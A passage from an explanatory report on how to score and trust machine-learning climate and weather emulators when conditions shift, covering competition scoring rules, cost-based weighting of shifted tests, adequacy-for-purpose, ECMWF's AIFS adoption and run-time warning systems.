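The speed-only entry scored zero for accuracy on both tests and earned small scores for obeying some physical laws, for example by not predicting negative currents. It still ranked third because full marks for speed were worth 40 points, more than the organisers' baseline model earned in total. The organisers removed it and one other speed-only entry by hand. A weighted average allows such a ranking because a high score on one criterion can make up for a zero on another.

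HyPowerFlow was the only one of the top three whose score did not fall on the shifted test. It uses a neural network only for a first guess, which a conventional solver then refines using the grid's equations.

A second rule ranks models by their worst result. Applied to these three scores, it would put the Toronto transformer first, because its lowest score, 0.33, is higher than any other entry's lowest score. HyPowerFlow's accuracy would not affect the result. If the rule covered only the two accuracy tests, HyPowerFlow would win easily, so the outcome depends heavily on which tests the organisers include. The rule can also favour a model that is mediocre in every regime over one that is excellent in nine and slightly worse in the tenth. And the hardest regime often has the fewest cases, so chance can decide the ranking.

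Organisers can instead set a pass mark for the shifted test and rank the passing models by ordinary skill. With a mark of 0.5, only HyPowerFlow and LEAP-PINN would remain, and HyPowerFlow would win. The speed-only entry would drop out automatically. A timid model gains little under this rule, since it still has to win on ordinary skill. But a model that narrowly misses the mark is excluded, however good it is otherwise, and a model that clears it by a wide margin gets no extra credit. Developers who know the test can also tune a model until it just passes.

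A competition on air flow around wings shows another weakness of thresholds. According to Yagoubi, Danan and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition*, each predicted quantity earned zero, one or two points, depending on which of two error thresholds it met. An error could therefore double under shift without losing a point, as long as it crossed neither threshold. The shifted test used flows with Reynolds numbers (a quantity that rises with air speed) above and below those in the training data, and it counted for 30% of the total score. A quarter of that 30% rewarded computing speed, which was almost identical on both tests, so accuracy and physical consistency under shift counted for only 22.5% of the total.

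OpenFOAM, the conventional solver that produced the reference data, scored 82.5% in this competition, with full marks for everything except speed. The winning emulator, which approximates OpenFOAM and ran about 163 times faster, scored 84.7%. Ranking the emulator higher is reasonable for engineers who want to screen thousands of designs quickly, but not for someone certifying one wing. Yagoubi and colleagues say that a scoring function must reflect the priorities of the task.

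Henn and colleagues avoid choosing weights by reporting five kinds of result without a total: average errors, trends, the response to El Niño, day-to-day variability, and the response to warmer oceans. Developers then have no weights to exploit, and users can apply their own. However, developers can advertise whichever result favours their model, and those with a model that makes cautious predictions can advertise how little its errors grow under shift. Readers who count wins are also using weights without noticing, because they give the warmer-ocean experiment 20% as one of five criteria.

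Some safeguards help whichever rule an evaluation uses. Yagoubi and colleagues recommend several evaluation sets and a hidden one for the final ranking. *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models* proposes that a trusted independent party regularly compare machine-learning and physics-based models, which would keep developers from choosing the tests for their own models.

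### A weight from probability and cost

A user who knows what a model is for can calculate the weight. Let p be the share of cases that will fall in unfamiliar conditions, and let c be the cost of an error there relative to an equally large error in familiar conditions. The expected loss is proportional to

(1 − p) · (error in familiar conditions) + p · c · (error in unfamiliar conditions)

Dividing by the sum of the two coefficients gives the weight on the shifted test:

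w = pc / (1 − p + pc)

If 5% of cases are unfamiliar and errors there do ten times as much harm, the weight on unfamiliar cases is w = 0.5 / (0.95 + 0.5), or about 34%. When a model's errors are equally large in both conditions, unfamiliar cases account for that share of its expected loss. The table shows how quickly the weight changes.

| Share of unfamiliar cases | Errors cost the same | Errors cost 10 times as much | Errors cost 100 times as much |
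|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 20% | 71% | 96% |

The weight should not depend on how hard the unfamiliar cases are, because the measured error already reflects their difficulty and a higher weight would count it twice. In the 5% example, if a model's error doubles under shift, unfamiliar cases carry 51% of its expected loss, but their weight stays at 34%.

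Evaluators also need to define the unfamiliar regime by something known before the outcome, such as the carbon dioxide concentration or the starting state of the atmosphere. Defining it by the outcome, for example as the days when a record was broken, brings back the forecaster's dilemma.

A representative test set of 1,000 cases would contain only 50 unfamiliar ones, but they would supply 34% of the score. A better design is to test 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar cases separately and combine the two averages with the calculated weights. This gives the unfamiliar average much less sampling error, if the cases are reasonably independent.

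The formula assumes that the shifted test resembles the unfamiliar conditions in which people will use the model. If the test represents only one of many possible shifts, giving it a high weight can select a model that copes with that shift alone. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports a related problem in general machine learning. Models had to recognise combinations of attributes missing from their training data, and those that did well on new combinations usually did poorly on familiar ones. The study therefore gave shifted data only a marginal weight when choosing between versions of a model. Selecting by ordinary validation accuracy usually worked better, although the chosen versions were still about 9% less accurate on average than the best available. The shifted validation data contained only one held-out combination, which may explain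 why they predicted performance on the others poorly.

### When nobody knows the probability

For a climate projection, p depends on future emissions, among other things, and there is no agreed probability for each emissions pathway. A user can still work out the value of p at which the choice between two models changes. If model A is better by a in familiar conditions and model B is better by b in unfamiliar ones, B is the better choice when p exceeds

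p* = a / (a + cb)

In the earlier example of two models whose ranking flipped when 4% of cases were rare, a was 0.1 K and b was 2.4 K. If errors in rare conditions do ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 0.4%, or one case in 240. The user only has to judge whether rare conditions will be more frequent than that, which is much easier than estimating their exact share.

Sometimes the plausible values of p lie on both sides of the threshold. A user can then compare how much average error each choice could add relative to the other and pick the model with the smaller maximum, which decision theorists call minimax regret. Suppose A leads by 0.5 K in familiar conditions, B leads by 1 K in unfamiliar ones, and errors matter equally in both. The threshold is 33%. If p could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, choosing B could add up to 0.35 K (at 10%), while choosing A could add at most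 0.10 K (at 40%), so A is the safer choice. If p could be as high as 60%, choosing A could add up to 0.40 K, and B becomes the safer choice. A rule based only on the worst conditions would pick B in both cases.

Simulations can narrow the range of p, the share of states that lie outside an emulator's training data. Researchers can run a physics-based model under several emissions pathways and count the simulated states that fall outside that data. This gives a separate p for each pathway and decade, and the weight on the shifted test would usually be larger for later decades. Evaluators could then recommend one model for the 2030s and another for the 2080s. A hybrid model can also change the balance between its components during a run, as one version of ICON does with its two convection rules.

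### Three designs for radiation

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues provide a real example of the trade-off. They compared model designs for calculating how much sunlight the ground absorbs and how much heat radiation reaches it from the air. They trained each design on one season in the northern mid-latitudes and used it to predict all four. The 12 inputs included temperature, humidity, cloud and the height of the sun.

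The simplest design is the physical formula, which has 38 adjustable parameters. It has separate equations for clear and cloudy skies and includes known laws, such as the rise of heat radiation with the fourth power of temperature. The largest design is a plain neural network with 8.4 million parameters. A split network falls between them, with 2.1 million parameters divided among four smaller networks, one for each combination of sky type and output. Each smaller network receives only the inputs relevant to its task. The split network blends its clear-sky and cloudy-sky results using the formula's estimate of cloudiness.

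The split network was more robust than the plain network but less accurate in its training season. Compared with the formula, it was less robust but more accurate in that season. This pattern held for all four training seasons, with ten random seeds for each network, although the researchers had tuned the designs only on summer data.

The ranking of the designs depends on how the evaluation measures robustness. The formula has the best relative error ratio, but the plain network was more accurate than the two more robust designs in every season tested, including those it had not trained on. Judged by absolute error, the plain network would therefore rank first however the seasonal tests were weighted.

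The following invented numbers match the order of the results and show how the choice works.

| Design | Error in training season | Error in new season | Relative error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 10 | 15 | 1.50 |
| Split network | 12 | 16 | 1.25 |
| Physical formula | 20 | 22 | 1.05 |

Suppose an evaluator divides the training-season errors by 10, so that the plain network scores 1, and combines them with the ratio, giving the ratio weight w. The plain network ranks first if w is below 44%, the split network if w is between 44% and 80%, and the formula if w is above 80%. If the evaluator uses the new-season error instead of the ratio, the plain network ranks first at every weight.

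The ratio helps developers see which designs learn relationships that hold across seasons, but someone choosing a model to use should compare absolute errors.

The formula could still be the right choice for a shift larger than the seasonal one. If the errors in the table kept growing linearly, the split network would overtake the plain network at twice the tested shift, and the formula would overtake the split network at four times, but the errors may not grow linearly. The seasonal shift is also larger than the change in ERA5 from climate change so far, so a shift two to four times as large would probably be far in the future, if it came at all. None of the designs takes carbon dioxide, methane or ozone as an input, so even the most robust one would miss the extra heat radiation that an increase in these gases sends to the ground.

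### Objections to counting shifted results

Many shifted tests are unrealistic, but they can still be useful because an idealised experiment isolates one response and makes a fault easier to find. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues point out, for example, that the oceans will never all warm by the same amount. Uniform ocean warming is nevertheless an established experiment for physics-based models, and Henn and colleagues took it from a project that compares how clouds respond to warming in different models. *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation* asks for a set of such simplified tests to check a model's basic behaviour. A model that cools the land when every ocean warms gets the direction of a basic response wrong, and there is little reason to trust it when the warming is uneven. A small difference from a physics-based model is much weaker evidence of a fault. This favours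 using idealised tests as pass-or-fail checks rather than graded scores.

Another objection is that some tests, such as the one with much warmer oceans, have no right answer. Beucler and colleagues point out that physics-based models have the same problem, since nobody can check them against a climate that hasn't been observed, and their estimates of long-run warming differ widely. Henn and colleagues use physics-based models to estimate which changes are plausible.

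Evaluators can use a plausible range to decide whether a model passes, but not to rank models finely. In AIMIP, the comparison with CM4 could rule out the models that cooled the land but could not show which of the others was most accurate. Evaluators can rank emulators of a particular simulation more finely if they have enough reference runs.

The remaining objection is that work on robustness takes money and time from improving ordinary skill, which benefits every user. ACE's development shows that the two need not compete. Beucler and colleagues report that ACE2S-SHiELD+, the version trained partly on randomly varying carbon dioxide, performed about as well as two earlier versions on the tests where those versions were strongest, despite its smaller training set. However, its developers first had to run new simulations to produce the training data.

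The split radiation network was more robust but somewhat less accurate, and its remedy may not work elsewhere. No similar remedy exists for models that learn only from the observed record. In image recognition, by contrast, models with better ordinary skill often did better under shift too, so spending on ordinary skill could improve both. Developers can find out whether the two improve together in their own field by scoring a few existing models on a shifted test.

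## When does a test give good reason to trust an emulator?

Weighting the scores from several tests helps a developer choose between two emulators, but the higher-scoring one may still be unfit for the job. Before relying on it, a user needs to know what researchers compared it with and how closely the test resembled the intended use, because these determine what a good result is evidence of.

### The simulation and the Earth

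Suppose an emulator copies a physics-based climate model. Its error about the real climate has two parts:

emulator − Earth = (emulator − simulation) + (simulation − Earth)

Testing an emulator on held-out runs of the simulation measures only the gap between the two. If the simulation's projection of a region's warming has a typical error of 1 K and the emulator adds an independent error of 0.2 K, the combined error is √(1² + 0.2²), or 1.02 K. Halving the emulator's own error reduces this only to 1.005 K. The two errors can also cancel, and then a more faithful emulator would be further from the truth.

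Nobody can measure how much a simulation differs from the Earth in a climate that has not occurred. Scientists still have some confidence in physics-based projections, partly because the models' main equations hold in any climate. That confidence extends to an emulator only where tests show that it matches the simulation, so a match in today's climate is not enough to justify the same confidence in the emulator's projections for 2080.

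Emulators trained on ERA5 copy its errors rather than a simulation's climate. Henn and colleagues acknowledge that observations poorly constrain ERA5's rainfall and some of its trends. *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (Schmidt, Benson and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing results with several observational products where possible. It also points out that an emulator is harder to check when it corrects a simulation's biases or merges several data sources, because no single reference shows what its output should be.

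*Building Confidence in Climate Model Projections* considers three kinds of support for a climate model: its fit to past observations, its agreement with other models, and background knowledge such as physical theory. Each gives some reason to think the model is adequate for long-term projections, but even together they do not guarantee that it is.

A climate model has to match the aspects of the past that its projection depends on, such as the recent trend. Climate scientists often call agreement with the past necessary, but a model that is 2 K too cold everywhere may still predict the right amount of warming.

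### Adequate for what?

Whether an error matters depends on what the user wants to do. In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher of science Parker (2020) argues that scientists should assess whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, not whether it is good in general. For repeated use, a model is adequate if people who use it in a given way, under given circumstances, are very likely to achieve their purpose.

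Parker's example is a model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict whether a storm will push the sea above a hazardous level within 48 hours. The circumstances of use include a working power supply and a climate like today's. In these terms, a distribution shift is a change of circumstances. The model stays the same, but the evidence for its adequacy no longer covers the circumstances in which people are using it.

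Whether a model can be trusted also depends on what the user does with its output. A forecasting centre that corrects a known bias can rely on a model that would mislead a planner who uses the raw output. Climate scientists already judge models by their use. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), they gave some CMIP6 models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

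In a direct test, researchers sample the intended use itself. Suppose a model succeeds in all of n independent trials. At 95% confidence, its failure rate is then below

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

so 60 successes out of 60 put the failure rate below about 5%. This covers only circumstances like those in the sample. If 10% of future cases fall outside them and nothing is known about the model there, the failure rate could be as high as 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%.

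Direct tests are often impossible. Parker notes, for example, that the world will follow at most one of the emissions scenarios that scientists simulate. When direct tests are impossible, researchers need to test indirectly, in other circumstances, and judge how much the difference matters. Parker gives the example of a model of how radioactive material would spread from a reactor in complex terrain, where success in simpler terrain would be only weak support for the model.

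Parker's account leaves open how to combine many partial results into one verdict. Another difficulty is that an emulator's developers may not know what people will use it for. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case in microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor evaluation tool when different people produce and use the data. The same objection applies to emulators, since anyone can download a published model. Schmidt and colleagues want developers to define the task with the emulator's eventual users and document the intended uses. They also expect users to do their own checks, because developers cannot anticipate every question.

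### One emulator, three uses

Suppose an emulator trained on ERA5 simulates the atmosphere in six-hour steps from ocean temperatures and carbon dioxide. A flood agency wants to use it to forecast next week's rain, estimate flood statistics over the next decade, and predict the effects of an emissions path that nobody has simulated.

The agency can test the emulator's week-ahead forecasts directly by running it every day for a year, starting from the same operational data it would use later, and scoring the forecasts against rain gauges. There is no leakage because the emulator cannot have trained on weather that had not yet happened. One year may contain no severe flood, however, so the agency also needs to test the emulator on past extreme events excluded from the training data.

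The flood statistics are harder to test because few floods happen at any one place in a decade. Suppose a river's true chance of a damaging flood is 10% a year and the emulator puts it at 5%. The chance of ten years without a flood is 35% at the true rate and 60% at the emulator's rate, so a decade without floods would hardly reveal the mistake. Across 100 similar rivers, we would expect about 100 floods in ten years at the true rate and about 50 at the emulator's. If the rivers flooded independently, the total would typically vary by about ten floods, and the error would be obvious. In practice one storm can flood many rivers, so the evidence is weaker than 100 independent rivers would provide.

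The agency should therefore test the emulator's heavy rainfall over many catchments in a recent held-out decade, and check that the emulator reproduces the trend up to that decade. Schmidt and colleagues also suggest testing impacts, which the agency could do by running the same river model on the emulator's rain and on a physics-based model's rain and comparing the resulting floods.

For the untried emissions path, the agency can begin by checking the emulator's design. Parker's example is a climate model with a slab ocean, which has no currents and so cannot show how they will change. An emulator without a carbon dioxide input is similarly unfit to predict the gas's direct effects. Our imaginary emulator has the input, but like ACE2-SHiELD it was trained on the historical record, so it needs runs in which carbon dioxide and ocean temperature vary separately. The agency has to compare these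 with runs of a physics-based model.

Theory provides further checks. *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models*, by Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues, lists two: water vapour should rise by about 7% per kelvin of warming, and global rainfall by only 1 to 2%. With 3 K of warming, vapour should rise by roughly 22% and rain by 3 to 6%, so an emulator that produced 20% more rain would be suspect.

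| Use | Best available test | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Next week's rain | A year of daily forecasts scored against gauges, plus held-out extremes | Rare events that the trial did not include |
| Flood statistics for the next decade | Heavy rain and trends in a held-out decade, pooled over many catchments, plus a river-model comparison | Warming beyond that decade, and very rare floods |
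| An untried emissions path | Reference runs that vary carbon dioxide and ocean temperature separately, checks against theory, comparison with several physics-based models | Whether the Earth would respond as the physics-based models do |

If the emulator disagrees with the physics-based models, it is not necessarily wrong, because biases in the physics-based models may explain the discrepancy, as Ullrich and colleagues caution. They describe the role of machine-learned models as unclear for tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, because the conditions lie so far outside the training data.

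### Who runs the tests

Developers run many of the tests of their own emulators and choose which comparisons to make and which results to publish. These choices can make a model look better than it is, as McGreivy and Hakim found when they checked speed claims for learned fluid solvers. But developers also know where to look for faults. ACE's developers, for example, showed that it responds incorrectly to an abrupt rise in carbon dioxide.

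AIMIP limits developers' choices through a common protocol, which also fixes the output format. The organisers published the outputs and the evaluation code, so anyone can repeat the analysis. The evaluation was not fully independent, because Henn ran it for all eight models and had also trained one of them, ACE2.1-ERA5. The paper does report a flaw in that model, which cooled the land when the oceans warmed.

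AIMIP's test years are already public, so the protocol depends on groups keeping them out of training. Real-time contests avoid this weakness. In ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, teams submit weekly probability forecasts of temperature, rainfall and air pressure three and four weeks ahead. Beucler and colleagues report that entering it exposed several faults in the hybrid model CliMA. For example, its developers had started the model with the same freezing condition wherever there was sea ice, instead of a map of the ice. This caused errors in polar temperature and pressure that lasted beyond the first week. The developers kept many of the resulting changes in later versions of their climate model. Weekly forecasts are too noisy to help much with some variables, including rainfall.

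Ullrich and colleagues propose an independent organisation that would check and collate results from all groups, using agreed measures, open code and published models. Developers might tune their models to the agreed measures. Ullrich and colleagues reply that tuning to many measures at once is nearly impossible, and that success would produce a more physically consistent model if the measures were well defined. Defining them well is hard, since ACE2-SOM's water budget balanced even though its rainfall was wrong.

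Researchers have also proposed tests that physics-based models rarely need. In a physics-based model, a disturbance at one grid point can spread only as fast as the equations allow. A neural network can pass information across the globe in a single step, so researchers can disturb one point and check that the effect does not travel faster than sound. In another test, Ullrich and colleagues gave a neural weather model an idealised starting state that was the same at every longitude. The forecast was stable and broadly realistic, but it soon showed the outlines of continents and mountains, because the model had learned the Earth's geography along with the physics.

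Outsiders can test only the models and forecasts they can obtain. Van Velthoven and colleagues chose their four AI ensembles partly by which had public forecast archives or downloadable models. They ran three of the models themselves and used the small version of GenCast. They call for open archives of ensemble forecasts, which would let outsiders evaluate the systems that forecasters use. Archives matter even more because a change in the verification data can reverse the ranking of two models, as the dispute over record-breaking weather showed.

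### Adoption at the European weather centre

ECMWF has adopted AI forecasts and kept its physics-based model, IFS. Slides published by GEWEX (2026), an international research project on water and energy in the climate system, describe how ECMWF's developers chose a version of their AI model, AIFS. The developers trained many configurations on a coarse grid of about one degree, retrained the most promising at about 30 km, and then validated those more rigorously before picking one. They compared the candidates with the previous AIFS and with IFS.

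ECMWF ran AIFS as an experimental model for some months and refined it with its member states and users. The model became fully operational on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), and an ensemble version followed later that year. For the ensemble, ECMWF reported improvements of up to 25% over its physics-based ensemble, but also worse forecasts higher in the atmosphere, such as for temperature at 100 hPa (roughly 16 km up). The deficit was smaller when ECMWF scored the forecasts against weather-balloon measurements instead of the IFS analysis, so part of it probably came from the choice of reference.

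The next upgrade involved a distribution shift. AIFS starts from conditions that IFS prepares, and on 12 May 2026 ECMWF replaced IFS with a new version that combines atmosphere, ocean and sea-ice observations differently. ECMWF published scores for January to March 2026 comparing the new AIFS ensemble's forecasts from the old and new starting conditions. Before the switch, it also ran the new systems alongside the old ones so that users could test the data. ECMWF attributes one weakness of the new AIFS to a probable shortage of training data on winter sea ice, and expects the weakness to shrink as the new IFS produces more of that data.

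These evaluations measure skill in current weather, which is what ECMWF's users need from a forecast. Florian Pappenberger, now ECMWF's Director-General, has described the two systems as complementary and left it to users to choose between them. ECMWF also has to keep IFS because AIFS cannot start a forecast without it. Beucler and colleagues warn that if physics-based modelling deteriorated, the training data and starting conditions of AI models would too.

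Climate emulators have had less practical use. Schmidt and colleagues examined the 60 papers that had cited ACE2 by mid-June 2026 and found only two that used it in a concrete application. They blame a lack of trust, but also difficulty of access and researchers' preference for familiar data. Citations miss any use outside academic journals, and counting them cannot show whether better tests would have increased use. The contrast with ECMWF is at least consistent with Parker's distinction, since a weather model is tested directly every day, whereas a climate emulator may never be tested directly on its most important use.

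### Warnings during use

A user does not have to settle every doubt before using an emulator. The system can watch for signs of trouble and switch to a physics-based model when they appear. Let s be the share of unfamiliar cases and d the share of those that the warning system catches. The overall failure rate is then

(1 − s) · f + s · (1 − d) · g + s · d · h

where f and g are the emulator's failure rates in familiar and unfamiliar cases, and h is that of the physics-based model. In the earlier example, s was 10%, f was 5%, and g could have been 100%, which gave 14.5%. If h is also 5%, a warning system that catches 80% of the unfamiliar cases cuts this upper limit to 6.9%. One that catches only 30% leaves it at 11.7%.

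False alarms reduce the savings. If the same system also flags 10% of the familiar cases, the physics-based model must run in 17% of all cases. An emulator that uses a hundredth of the computing would then reduce total computing by a factor of about 5.6 instead of 100. This hardly matters to ECMWF, which runs both systems anyway, but it matters a great deal to someone who chose an emulator for its speed in order to simulate 10,000 years.

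The safeguard therefore depends on d, which researchers can estimate only by testing the system on unfamiliar cases. Each of the several ways to generate a warning can miss certain errors.

**Unfamiliar inputs.** A novelty detector learns which inputs are common in the training data and flags the rest. It has to check combinations of inputs as well as single ones. Like the familiarity measure that Li and colleagues used for materials, it predicts errors only on average.

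In *Beyond the Training Data*, Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025) built the version of ICON that blends a learned rule for convection, the rising air in thunderstorms, with a conventional one. The learned rule is a neural network trained on data from a different climate model. The network also predicts its own error, and that prediction determines how much weight each rule gets. The predicted error was largest in moist, unstable air.

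Several of these mixtures gave better results than the conventional rule alone, for example on rainfall statistics, and the simulations stayed stable for 20 years. Versions that relied entirely on the network were also stable when the researchers added noise to its training inputs, so stability did not depend on the fallback. Heuer and colleagues tuned the mixture to recent observations and ran it with historical ocean temperatures, so these runs do not show whether the network's confidence would fall in a much warmer climate. The error estimate is learned from the training data and could also fail in such a climate. Heuer and colleagues concede that a separate novelty detector might be more reliable outside the training range, although their method is easier to use.

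**Disagreement within an ensemble.** If every member comes from one network with different random draws, the spread mainly shows the range of weather that the network predicts. Differences between separately trained networks can reveal more, though the networks may all share a mistake. Beucler and colleagues add that in some models trained on reanalysis, small differences in the starting state don't grow as they would in the real atmosphere. The members then agree more than they should.

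A neural weather model can produce plausible maps from meaningless input. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) replaced the starting state of an NVIDIA model with random numbers, scaled to match the range of real data but with no weather patterns in them. Within a few six-hour steps, the model produced smooth, coherent weather maps. A forecaster who saw only the later maps would have had no reason to doubt them.

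Another part of the experiment did produce a warning. When Lizerbram and colleagues added noise whose average was not zero, which shifted whole fields up or down, the forecasts became nonsensical within a few steps. Even the smallest shift was 2% of a variable's mean, or nearly 6 K for surface temperature. Noise that averaged zero had a much milder effect. The forecast track of Hurricane Florence stayed accurate up to a noise level of 10% of each variable's standard deviation, and at 50% it still ran in roughly the right direction. The model smoothed away much of the noise, which helps when measurements are imperfect but also removes evidence that the input was wrong.

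Physical checks can catch errors that are easy to miss on a map. Ullrich and colleagues suggest checking for negative amounts of water and for air near the ground that holds more vapour than is physically possible. In the 1,000-year run in which ACE2S-SHiELD+ became unstable, an alarm on stratospheric water would have gone off before most of the surface warming occurred.

An alarm also has to sound early enough for the physics-based model to help. If the physics-based model takes over a rollout that has already drifted, it continues from the wrong climate. The user needs to save states during the rollout and restart from one saved before the drift began, which may be well before the alarm.
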